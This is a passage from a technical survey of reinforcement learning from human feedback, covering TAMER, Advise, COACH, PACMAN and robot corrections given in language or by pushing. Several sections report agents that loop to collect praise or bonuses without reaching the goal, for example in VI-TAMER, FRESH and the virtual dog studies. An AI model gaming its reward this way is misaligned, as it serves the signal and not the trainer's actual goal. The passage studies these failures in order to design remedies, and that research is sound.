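VI-TAMER can update all 30 cells 40 times per move, but no planner could do this in a task with billions of states. Knox and Stone therefore tested a version that plans with UCT, the tree search described earlier. This version simulates paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position, so it updates nearby cells far more often than distant ones.

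This version did much worse in the continuing task. With γ = 0.99, the typical agent took 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for an agent that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that generous feedback is again the cause. All values start at 0, so praise makes the cells near the agent look better than cells it has never considered. The agent stays where it is, which leads to more updates and more praise for the same cells. It has little reason to go to the water, and it can't learn that the cells near the water are good until it gets there.

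With this planner, making the task continuing did not clearly improve overall performance, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. After finding the shortest route, 4 of 11 agents in the continuing task later went back to a worse one, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task. The groups are too small to be sure of this difference.

Results were somewhat better with the 19 Mountain Car models. Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, saving an average of 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance still dropped sharply above 0.9, and the best discount factor, 0.7, was not significantly better than a discount factor of 0.

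In the last study, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the earlier episodic task, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, since the agent could stop the punishment only by reaching the water. Constant punishment would now drive the agent into the pit instead. VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best on every measure.

In the episodic version, agents that planned with UCT were significantly more likely to reach the water ten times than agents that updated every cell. Knox and Stone attribute this to UCT being the weaker planner, which made it less likely to find the loops that accumulated positive reward. Weaker planning can therefore improve task performance when the reward is wrong.

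### What the remedies cost

A short horizon is the simplest way to prevent positive circuits, and designers had used one for years without discussing it. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors from earlier work on human reward, some of them by writing to the researchers. Most were between 0.7 and 0.9, while those for programmed rewards are usually about 0.9 or higher. The one system with γ = 0.99 made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so it discounted a reward one second away to about 13% of its value.

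A short horizon means more work for the trainer, who has to teach the agent what to do in every kind of situation and teach it again if the route changes. The agent is also unlikely to find a better solution than the trainer's.

A continuing task allows a longer horizon, but so far this has worked well only when the agent could update every state. The trainer's feedback must also be more positive on the way to the goal than anywhere else. If a loop earned more praise per move than the route to the goal, a far-sighted agent would still choose the loop.

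Two other remedies change the feedback. A designer could convert all of it to negative numbers, so that no loop has a positive total. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every way of ending the task is good, and the trainer could no longer teach the agent to avoid a bad ending, such as falling into a pit. Alternatively, the goal could give a positive reward forever after the agent reaches it. A continuing task has much the same effect, since reaching the goal is then worth the discounted value of starting again. But if the designer chooses the reward, it has to be large enough to beat the best loop, and nobody knows in advance how much reward that loop will give.

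The planner could also start with higher estimates for unfamiliar states, to draw the agent away from the praised area. If the estimates were too high, the agent would explore almost everything and ignore much of the trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone expect this would frustrate and confuse trainers. They suggest starting from something like the average reward, but did not test this. They recommend a short horizon for practical systems.

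### Combining approval with a task reward

When a task reward exists, human feedback can help an agent learn without defining the goal. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of using a finished TAMER model to help an agent that learns from the task reward. The agent used Sarsa on Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, and each condition had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. They used two models, one from a trainer with average results and one from the best of the 19 trainers.

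The table compares each method's total task reward over the whole run with that of Sarsa alone. It covers agents whose value estimates started low, because nearly all the methods worked better that way.

| How the agent used the model Ĥ | Result |
|---|---|
| Added Ĥ to the task reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Used Ĥ as an extra input when estimating values | Worse |
| Set the initial value estimates from Ĥ | No consistent improvement |
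| Added Ĥ permanently to the value estimates | Better |
| Gained an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the average one |
| Added Ĥ to the values only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best |
| Let TAMER choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
| Turned Ĥ into a potential | Little effect |

The fading weights and probabilities fell by 2% after each episode, so about 13% of the initial influence remained after 100 episodes. Most of the methods that improved on Sarsa's final performance still outperformed it when Sarsa alone had 1,000 episodes to learn, so the human model did more than speed up learning.

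The potential's failure is surprising, given the guarantee that comes with potentials. Knox and Stone set Φ(s) to the highest approval that any action could earn in state s. If a trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every move right, Φ equals 1 in every cell before the goal. The shaping reward was proportional to the undiscounted difference between two potentials, so it would be 0 for every move between these cells and would not convey her advice. Knox and Stone conclude that the feedback mostly showed which action was best in each state and gave little information about which states were better. They add that trainers may have learned to give this kind of feedback because TAMER made no use of any other.

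Starting with high value estimates caused a different problem. The trainer's model steered the agent towards good actions, whose estimates fell as it tried them, while untried bad actions still had high estimates.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four most successful methods on Mountain Car and Cart Pole. They also varied how strongly the human model influenced the agent, because the earlier study had reported only the best setting for each method. The two methods that changed only the choice of action, action biasing and control sharing, did best on both tasks and worked over a wider range of settings. Adding Ĥ to the task reward made no significant difference on Cart Pole, even at its best setting.

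Their explanation is that a designer adds human reward to improve the agent's exploration, but changing the reward does this only indirectly and distorts the values the agent learns. Action biasing guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from the task reward. It resembles PIES, except that it adds the trainer's immediate approval rather than a long-term value learned from her advice, so approval can't build up around a loop. The evidence comes from two simple tasks and three models of human feedback, and one of the researchers trained the model for Cart Pole.

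In those tests, the trainer had finished before the agent began learning from the task reward. Knox and Stone (2012) also describe a version in which she can step in at any time. A fixed fading schedule would not suit this version, because she might return after her influence had faded. Instead, the model's influence rises in the parts of the task where she has recently given feedback and slowly falls when she stops. They report that both action biasing and control sharing worked here.

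### From simple features to images

Early TAMER agents relied on features that researchers had designed for each task. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to tasks with high-dimensional states, such as images. Like the original, it learns from the trainer's numerical feedback and ignores any reward from the environment.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) combines human feedback with the game score in Bowling and Skiing, two Atari games chosen because the leading algorithms of the time played them worse than people did. The operator reviews recordings of the agent's earlier play and marks actions or whole situations as good or bad. She can also say that she can't tell, or skip the rest of a recording. Her reaction time isn't a problem because she doesn't give feedback live, and she never has to decide how much a move is worth.

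A neural network learns to predict the operator's judgements in situations she has not seen. It has several output branches, each trained on a different random sample of her feedback, and the program treats disagreement between them as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. The agent gets a bonus of 1 for taking the action that the network rates highest, but only if the branches agree closely enough. The operator's judgements of whole situations contribute to a second bonus.

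FRESH scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing. But it gives a fixed bonus for good actions and never subtracts it later. The confidence check filters out the network's low-confidence predictions, but it doesn't stop the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly by looping through actions that the operator considered good.

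## Whether feedback is a reward, a comparison or advice about the action

An agent that goes in circles to collect praise treats the praise as a reward, but the trainer may not have meant it that way. When she says "good" as the agent steps right in the corridor, she could mean that the move was correct or that it was better than what the agent usually does, or she could be urging the agent towards the move she wants next. A program has to assume one of these meanings before it can use the feedback.

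### What people mean by a reward

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied 18 people training the cake-baking agent in Sophie's Kitchen. The agent was an ordinary Q-learner in a world of about 10,000 states. Trainers sent it rewards between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show what a reward was about. These clicks did not change how the agent learned from the reward. The researchers recorded them only to find out what the trainers were trying to say.

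Q-learning always applies a reward to something that has already happened, so trainers should have clicked on the object that the agent had just used. For 8 of the 18 people, fewer than half of the clicks were on that object. The clearest examples of trainers doing otherwise came when the agent was facing the shelf and the trainer rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still there. The agent had done nothing with the object to earn a reward, so the trainer could only have meant "use this next". Fifteen people gave rewards like this, although the instructions had described the messages as feedback.

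A learner that treats such a reward as feedback on its last action can learn the opposite of what the trainer wants. Suppose an agent in the corridor has just stepped left, from cell 3 to cell 2, and the trainer sends +1 to urge it back to the right. A Q-learner credits the +1 to the step left.

The trainers also adapted to the agent. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and several said in interviews that they thought the agent would learn better from praise. Over the first three quarters of training, the trainers gave more and more rewards per action, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline as the novelty wore off. Many said they had realised their feedback was helping. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference.

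A separate channel can help with encouragement as well as guidance. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment in which trainers had a button just for motivating the agent. They used the evaluation channel less to encourage it, and the agent's performance improved.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use feedback as an incentive or as a signal. Their trainers taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. The grid had nine tiles, and the correct route took four moves. A trainer who meant feedback as an incentive would avoid rewarding the dog for walking in circles, while one who was only marking moves as correct or incorrect would have no reason to avoid this.

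In the first experiment, 39 people each judged all 24 possible steps on the grid, one at a time, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them rewarded at least one loop. This result didn't depend on how the researchers scored the scale, because they had also asked each person whether a dog would prefer, for example, two scoldings and two praises to nothing at all. The results were almost the same for another 80 people, who used scales with only physical feedback or only words.

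However, the trainers differed in what they praised. Fifteen of the 39 broadly praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction, a pattern neither theory had predicted.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs that really learned from them, over ten short "game days". Some dogs maximised the feedback. Others treated it as evidence and used Bayes' rule to infer which policy the trainer was teaching. Trainers taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind consistently learned to enter the house. The others walked up and down the path collecting praise. Every kind of dog could still learn the task from a simulated trainer that rewarded only reaching the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

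Among the dogs that maximised feedback, those that planned with a model of the grid were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people cut their praise when a dog exploited it, and the planning dogs got slightly more praise along the way. The people who trained Knox and Stone's far-sighted frogs did adapt, mostly by switching to punishment. Their sessions could last 300 moves, compared with at most 100 in Ho's study, so Ho's trainers may have had too little time to find out what was wrong.

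### Feedback as a label on the action

If feedback is a signal about which action is correct, a program can use it as evidence without turning it into reward. Griffith and colleagues' Advise algorithm does this. After an action, the person may label it "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C.

Suppose that before any feedback, an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the person then labels it right r times and wrong w times. The probability of getting those labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ if the action is right, and (1 − C)ʳCʷ if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right is the first of these divided by their sum. Opposite labels cancel, so only the net count Δ = r − w matters:

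P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the person is right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), a net count of 2 labels in favour gives a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and a net count of −2 gives 0.06. If she is right only 55% of the time, two labels in favour raise the probability to 0.60. At C = 0.5, her labels have no effect.

The agent also learns from the task reward, using a version of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose bad luck has led the agent in cell 3 of the corridor to give moving right only a 30% chance of being best. Two "right" labels from a person with C = 0.8 raise this to about 87%. If the agent later becomes sure from its own experience, that experience outweighs the labels.

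Labels used in this way can't create a positive circuit. They make the agent more likely to go right in each cell, but the agent gains nothing by stepping back to earn another label.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid and Frogger on a 4-by-4 grid. They used a program in place of a person so that they could control how often it gave labels and how often the labels were correct. They compared Advise with adding feedback to the task reward, and with action biasing and control sharing, the two methods that had worked best for Knox and Stone. The table gives the results for Pac-Man and then Frogger, averaged over 500 runs. A score of 0 means the learner did as well as it did without feedback, and a negative score means it did worse.

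| Labels | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, all correct | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| One move in ten, all correct | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Half of moves, 80% correct | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Every move, 55% correct | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

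Advise came first in six of the eight tests. Its main advantage was that nearly useless labels did it almost no harm, while they badly hurt the other methods in Pac-Man. The comparison somewhat favoured Advise, because it was given the true value of C while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. The researchers reply that knowing C would not have told them how to set the other methods. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Advise still helped without retuning, and the other three methods had almost no effect.

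Adding the feedback to the reward also produced loops. In Frogger, the agent could loop forever if a label was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came close enough to drive it away.

With real people, nobody knows C exactly. When the true value was 0.8 and the program assumed 0.55, the labels were almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but it is risky because a single mistaken label then makes the agent certain that a good action is wrong, until another label cancels it.

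### Objections to treating feedback as a label

One of the paper's reviewers objected that Advise still turns labels into values, because it adds them up to get Δ. Griffith and colleagues answered that Δ only sets the probability of taking an action and never enters the agent's estimates of future reward. This seems to deal with the problem of loops. Praise is dangerous as a reward because an agent can add it up over future moves, whereas Advise adds up only what the person has already said about one action in one state.

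Another reviewer raised the harder problem that labels which are correct early in training can mislead the agent later. A trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain, for example, first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The researchers replied that labels guide exploration, and that what the agent has learned from the task reward should take over once the trainer stops rewarding the early steps.

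That could take a long time, because silence doesn't change the count. With C = 0.8, each net label multiplies the odds by 4, so ten of them put the odds at about a million to one. The agent would then prefer another action only if its own experience favored that action by more than a million to one. The formula also treats each label as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again, so repetition can make the agent confident in a mistake.

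### Real teachers and their silences

Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The avatar paused after each move to give them time. Q-learning agents then used the labels while playing 1,000 games, with C set to 0.7. For comparison, a simulated teacher judged the same moves against a policy that always won.

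| Source of the labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The simulated teacher did worse than the researchers had expected because it accepted only one way of winning, while people approved of any sensible move. Experiments with simulated advisers may therefore sometimes underestimate how well people would do. But the pauses removed the problem of reaction time, so people would probably do worse if they had to comment on a moving agent.

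The volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves. In the recordings, treating silence as approval helped the agents learn more than treating it as disapproval did, even when the researchers had told people that the agent would take silence to mean it could have done better. Telling people that silence would count as approval made their labels less useful, with scores of 447 and 371.

The evidence does not yet show that silence generally means approval. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, and labeling every move good also beat labeling every move bad. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) use more flexible algorithms that interpret feedback according to the trainer's strategy, including whether she uses silence as a signal.

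### Feedback as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour

Advise assumes that a correct action stays correct however well the agent is performing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that people judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. Some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green tiles, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and some saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route.

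The dog behaved this way for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared people's reactions to its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Trainers praised a dog that had been bad for the same step that they punished in the other dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior in that state. Suppose an agent in the corridor always goes right except in cell 3, where it goes right half the time. Moving right in cell 3 has an advantage of 0.16. The advantage drops to 0.02 once the agent goes right there nine times out of ten, and to 0 once it always does. A trainer who bases feedback on the advantage therefore gives less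 praise as the agent improves.

The results support the general idea better than the exact formula. The "alright" dog was doing what it had always done, so its advantage was about 0, yet it got the harshest feedback on average. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, a dog performed perfectly for a week, and people praised its correct steps less over time. But they still gave about 0.43 on a scale where a few treats counted as 1, while the formula predicts 0.

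### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It adapts a standard design with two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic learns the value function V and calculates an error after each move:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive error means that the move turned out better than expected, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. On average, this error equals the advantage. COACH therefore removes the critic and uses the person's feedback f in its place:

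θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, α is a step size, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on the actions it takes most often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

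If a trainer is generous with praise and adds the same amount to her feedback for every action in a state, this update stays the same on average. Silence counts as f = 0 and changes nothing.

A small wheeled robot running COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds using camera images. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each button press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. It also kept a fading record of previous moves, called an eligibility trace, so that feedback could affect earlier actions too. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

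TAMER managed only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught it to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. Later she gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off. TAMER had used the small reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying, whereas COACH makes an action more likely after any praise. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suit COACH, so the test is only modest evidence of how COACH would work for other trainers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

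### When the trainer means something else

A trainer does not say which kind of feedback she is giving. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH behaves when she gives the task reward for each move, a label of 1 or 0, or the advantage. They found that the original version can settle on a bad policy because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going right is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH goes left whatever γ is.

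Their corrected version, E-COACH, credits each move with all the feedback that follows it, discounted. If the feedback is the advantage, the later comments average out to zero, so only the comment on the move itself matters. If it is the task reward, E-COACH becomes an ordinary reinforcement learner. Shah and colleagues also prove that E-COACH works with labels, and in tests on a 10-by-10 grid it did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with labels but badly with task rewards, because it uses only the next reward.

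The proof for labels assumes that following the trainer's policy earns 1s forever, but in tasks with a goal, such as the corridor, the 1s stop when the agent reaches the goal. Adding up the labels over time turns them into a flat bonus of 1 for each move right, which, as before, makes the agent turn back at cell 3.

### A planner that checks the advice

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Joint Planning and Learning Framework for Human-Aided Decision-Making*, combine the comparison reading with a planner and a task reward. Their system, PACMAN (unrelated to the game), starts with rules that describe what each action requires and what it changes. It then repeats the following steps:

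1. The program samples actions from the current policy to decide which moves the planner may use in each state.
2. The planner looks for a sequence of these moves that reaches the goal, allowing longer sequences if it finds none.
3. The agent carries out the plan, and after each move the critic calculates its error δ from the task reward and updates V.
4. If the person has commented on the move, her feedback replaces δ in the update to the policy. Otherwise the program uses δ.

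The person's feedback isn't used to update V, so bad advice can't corrupt the agent's estimates of the task reward. But if the person commented on every move, the policy would stop learning from the task reward.

Lyu and colleagues tested PACMAN with simulated feedback in two small grid worlds. In one, a misleading adviser encouraged the agent to step into dangerous cells, each with a 10-point penalty. In the other, a passenger gave a taxi the wrong location and encouraged it to attempt a pick-up there. PACMAN learned quickly in both, even when the simulation gave feedback only half the time and reversed 30% of it. In the taxi task, misleading feedback greatly slowed the three other methods, including PACMAN without its planner.

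The planner was therefore the main reason the system resisted bad advice in the taxi task. Its rules allowed a taxi to pick up a passenger only where the passenger was, so it never planned the pick-up that the adviser wanted. The rules would not have blocked a mistaken hint about something they did not cover.

### Telling the agent what to do

Trainers who reward an empty bowl are trying to tell the agent what to do next, using a signal meant for judging what it has already done. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared these two forms of advice. Twenty students with no experience of machine learning helped an agent with the Mountain Car task, after the researchers had explained how to solve it. Ten of them approved or disapproved of the agent's last action, which added or subtracted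 1 from its reward. The other ten told the agent to go left or right, and it obeyed. Both groups had half a second per move to respond.

The students who gave instructions advised on nearly twice as large a share of the moves as the others, their advice was almost twice as accurate, and they kept helping for longer. An instruction can also contain more information. Choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits, compared with one for a yes or no.

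The sample was small, and the researchers used an unusually lenient significance threshold for the questionnaire results. They set it at p = 0.1146, exactly the value they obtained for one difference they reported as significant, in how well people felt the agent followed their advice. The gap in accuracy is larger, but part of it may come from timing. Someone judging a move has half a second to react before the next one, and a late "yes" counts towards the wrong action. Bignold and colleagues also cite Griffith's tests as evidence that agents learn faster from instructions, but those tests compared different ways of using the same right-or-wrong labels.

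Giving advice can also become tedious. In a study by Cakmak and Thomaz that Bignold and colleagues describe, a learner constantly asked its teachers questions, and some teachers said they stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching. Letting people choose when to speak avoids the questions, but advising on one move after another is still repetitive.

### Whether trainers can tell what they have changed

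The comparison reading assumes that a trainer knows roughly how the agent behaves now. Ho and colleagues tested this with 37 people who trained a dog over eight game days and rated it after each one. Their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. They were much worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44.

They were also wrong about why the dog improved, because the researchers had programmed its improvement in advance and the feedback had no effect on it. All 37 people still rated their training above the midpoint of the scale, and none said that the dog was completely unresponsive. A user's impression that her feedback works is therefore weak evidence that it does, especially if the agent is also learning from a task reward. The people in Sophie's Kitchen did notice that clicking on objects had no effect,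 but they could compare it with giving ordinary rewards.

### Choosing a reading, and what happens when the person is wrong

A reward suits feedback about something that matters every time it happens, such as a passenger's discomfort when a taxi brakes hard. "That was right" is a label, and "better than last time" is a comparison. "Go right" and a reward for the empty bowl are instructions about the next action. People can send all of these with a single button, so the evidence favours giving instructions a separate control.

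The choice also determines how far a mistake spreads. Suppose a trainer wrongly punishes the agent three times for moving right from cell 3 of the corridor, which is the move that reaches the goal:

| How the program uses the mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| It learns to predict a reward of −1 for the move and adds this to the task reward | Reaching the goal is now worth 0, so the agent has no reason to go there from any cell |
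| It counts three "wrong" labels, with C = 0.8 | The odds are 64 to 1 against moving right in cell 3, until the agent's own experience outweighs them |
| It treats the punishment as a negative advantage, as in COACH | Moving right from cell 3 becomes less likely, and only further feedback can correct this |
| It replaces the critic's error with the punishment, as in PACMAN | The policy gets worse at first, but the task reward can repair it once the trainer stops |
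| It takes the punishment as an instruction to go left | The agent turns back each time, but is free to go right when she says nothing |

Advise lets a designer state in advance how far to trust the trainer. But it uses one value of C for all her feedback, and she may be reliable about most of the corridor and consistently wrong about cell 3.

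## When a hint corrects the goal

A person who tells a robot arm to keep away from a bottle may be helping it plan or correcting its goal. If the arm is stuck behind the bottle and has to go around it, the goal was right and the best policy should stay the same. If the bottle is full and she would accept a slower delivery to avoid a spill, the goal left out something she cares about, so the best policy should change.

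Policy invariance is useful for the first purpose but prevents a hint from serving the second. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in four moves, passing right beside the bottle on the second, or in six moves by going around. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.729 and the long one 0.590. If a designer gives the cell beside the bottle a potential of −1, the robot loses 0.9 on entering the cell and gains 1 on leaving it, which cancel after discounting. The short route is still worth 0.729, so the robot takes it. A penalty of 0.5 for entering the cell, with no matching gain for leaving it, lowers the short route's value to 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.279, so the robot goes around.

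The wording of a hint often doesn't reveal its purpose. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. "Clean only the living room" changes the goal, and "Don't go into the bathrooms!" adds a constraint. An instruction to go to the right end of the wall helps a robot that can't find the way into a room. All three are instructions about where to go, but a program has to treat them differently.

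### From a sentence to a new plan

Sharma and colleagues worked with a robot arm that moves among objects on a table. Its planner minimises the sum of a task cost, which is the straight-line distance to the goal, and a base cost, which keeps the arm away from collisions and its joint limits. The planner searches only for improvements close to its current plan, so an object in the way can trap the arm where every small detour increases the distance to the goal.

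A correction changes the costs as follows:

1. The person gives an instruction, such as "go to the left of the bottle".
2. A neural network takes the sentence, an overhead image and the arm's position. It produces a cost map, with a number for each position, and a mask that marks where the map applies. A second cost map covers speed.
3. If the mask covers the whole image, the program treats the sentence as a constraint and adds its cost for the rest of the task.
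4. If the mask covers only a path, the program treats the sentence as a subgoal. It switches off the task cost until the arm has nearly reached the subgoal, then switches it back on.
5. The planner looks for the best plan under the new total cost.

Switching off the task cost matters because the pull towards the goal trapped the arm. A bonus for reaching the subgoal would have to outweigh that pull, and someone would have to guess its size. Once the task cost returns, the arm heads for its original goal. A constraint, however, stays in force, so it can permanently change which plan is best.

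The researchers trained the network on simulated scenes containing two of four household objects. For a sentence that named a destination, they took a path that reached it and set the cost at each point to the distance remaining along the path. For an instruction to avoid an object, they made the cost rise towards the object's centre.

The planner alone failed on 6.4% of the test problems. With one correction, the arm succeeded on 81% of these, and with two it succeeded on 93%. Over all the problems, success rose from 94% to 98% with one correction and 99% with two. These figures measure how much the corrections helped the planner search, since it already had the right coordinates and a trial succeeded if the arm came within 20 pixels of them. When the researchers withheld the coordinates and described the goal only in words, the arm succeeded on 29% of the hard problems and 65% overall.

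Constraints were easier for the network than subgoals. On problems that the planner could solve, it followed every instruction about speed and 95% of instructions to stay away from something. It followed only 45% of instructions to go to the left of an object, and this rate fell from 82% on short paths to 12% on long ones. The network only has to locate an object to avoid it, but a subgoal requires an unbroken path, and many failures came from gaps in the mask. If the scene contained two identical objects, the network drew paths to both. On a real arm, the system followed 17 of 20 instructions with new wording but only 4 of 10 that referred to unfamiliar objects.

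### Editing the path, the cost or the movement

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) separates understanding the sentence from changing the motion. The program lists the changes it can make: closer to or further from each object in view, and up, down, left, right, forward or back. Each change has a few plain-language descriptions. A small language model finds the description closest in meaning to what the person said. If no description matches well, the program can tell the person so instead of applying the closest one. Otherwise it moves the points of the planned path in the chosen direction. If the change is relative to an object, it moves only the points within a fixed radius of that object. An optimiser then adjusts the path so that the arm can physically follow it.

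ExTraCT requires no training on robot data, and when it fails, a person can see whether the program misunderstood the words or bent the path badly. In user studies in simulation and on a real arm, people preferred its results in about 80% of cases over those of LaTTe, a network that turns a sentence and a path directly into a new path. But ExTraCT edits the path and leaves the cost function unchanged. If the planner later replanned from scratch, it would return to the route the person had rejected, unless the program reapplied the correction. The size of the change is also fixed, so "a little further from the bottle" and "much further" have the same effect. Maurya et al. (2025), in *OVITA*, object that handmade features limit what such a system can handle, and that earlier methods cannot follow exact instructions such as "Go left by 0.3".

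The most promising successor to cost editing is *OopsieRecover* (2026), because its costs also specify when a correction applies. It turns human corrections into small programs for robots whose policies go directly from images and instructions to actions. Suppose a robot hits a coffee machine while placing a mug on a tray, and a person steers it clear. Her exact movements suit only that arrangement of objects, but her purpose, to keep clear of the machine while moving towards the tray, applies much more widely. The program expresses this purpose as

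cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. The correction term describes how the objects should be placed relative to each other, and the task term favours continued progress on the task. If λ is too small, the robot might stay far from the machine and never deliver the mug. If it is too large, the robot might hit the machine again. Sharma and colleagues' constraints have no gate, so an instruction to avoid the bottle would still apply when the next step was to pick it up.

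*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also applies cost editing to driving. A planner samples many sequences of controls and scores each one on speed and collision probability. A language model adjusts the cost function when the passenger makes a request or the car meets a new situation. Between adjustments, the planner keeps running at high frequency, so it can choose the car's next movement without waiting for the language model.

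With a penalty, a planner will accept some risk of hitting the bottle if that saves enough time. If the person meant "never", a hard constraint is a better match. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes work by Santos and colleagues in which spoken or written feedback updates safety constraints during a task, and the controller then keeps the robot within them.

Some corrections change only the robot's movements, not its cost function or goal. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) adds a short movement to the actions a fixed robot policy already takes. In one example, a robot has to put a mug in a microwave, and the correction is to move slightly forward and down between 2.6 and 2.8 seconds into the attempt. The robot repeats this movement on every later trial. The person and the robot agree on the goal, and the correction is worthwhile if it rescues more trials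 than it spoils.

### A push as evidence about what the person wants

People also correct robots by pushing them. A conventional robot arm yields to a push like a spring and returns to its old path when the person lets go. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold it down the whole way. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

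They assume that the person wants the robot to maximise θ · Φ(ξ). Here ξ is the robot's path, Φ(ξ) is a list of its features, such as its total height above the table, and θ is a list of weights saying how much each feature matters. The person knows θ and the robot has to estimate it. Whenever she pushes, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It works out the path she seems to want, ξ_H, by bending its planned path ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push.
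2. It updates its weights: θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)], where α is a step size.
3. It plans a new path that maximises θ · Φ(ξ) and follows it for the rest of the task.

Suppose height is the only feature, its weight starts at 0, and α is 0.1. If the planned path has a total height of 10 and the push lowers that total to 7, the weight becomes 0.1 × (7 − 10) = −0.3. Height now counts against a path, so the planner chooses a lower path for the mug. If the new path is still too high, she can push again. Once the path suits her, she stops pushing, and the weight stops changing.

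The update comes from a model of the person. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the better a path is by her own weights, the more likely she is to push towards it, and that she prefers pushes that change the path less. They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights. With some approximations, the update gives the most probable weights under these assumptions.

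In this scheme, a push carries no reward, so the robot gains nothing by provoking more pushes. The objective also penalizes human effort. This avoids the problem with Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents, whose reward was the praise itself.

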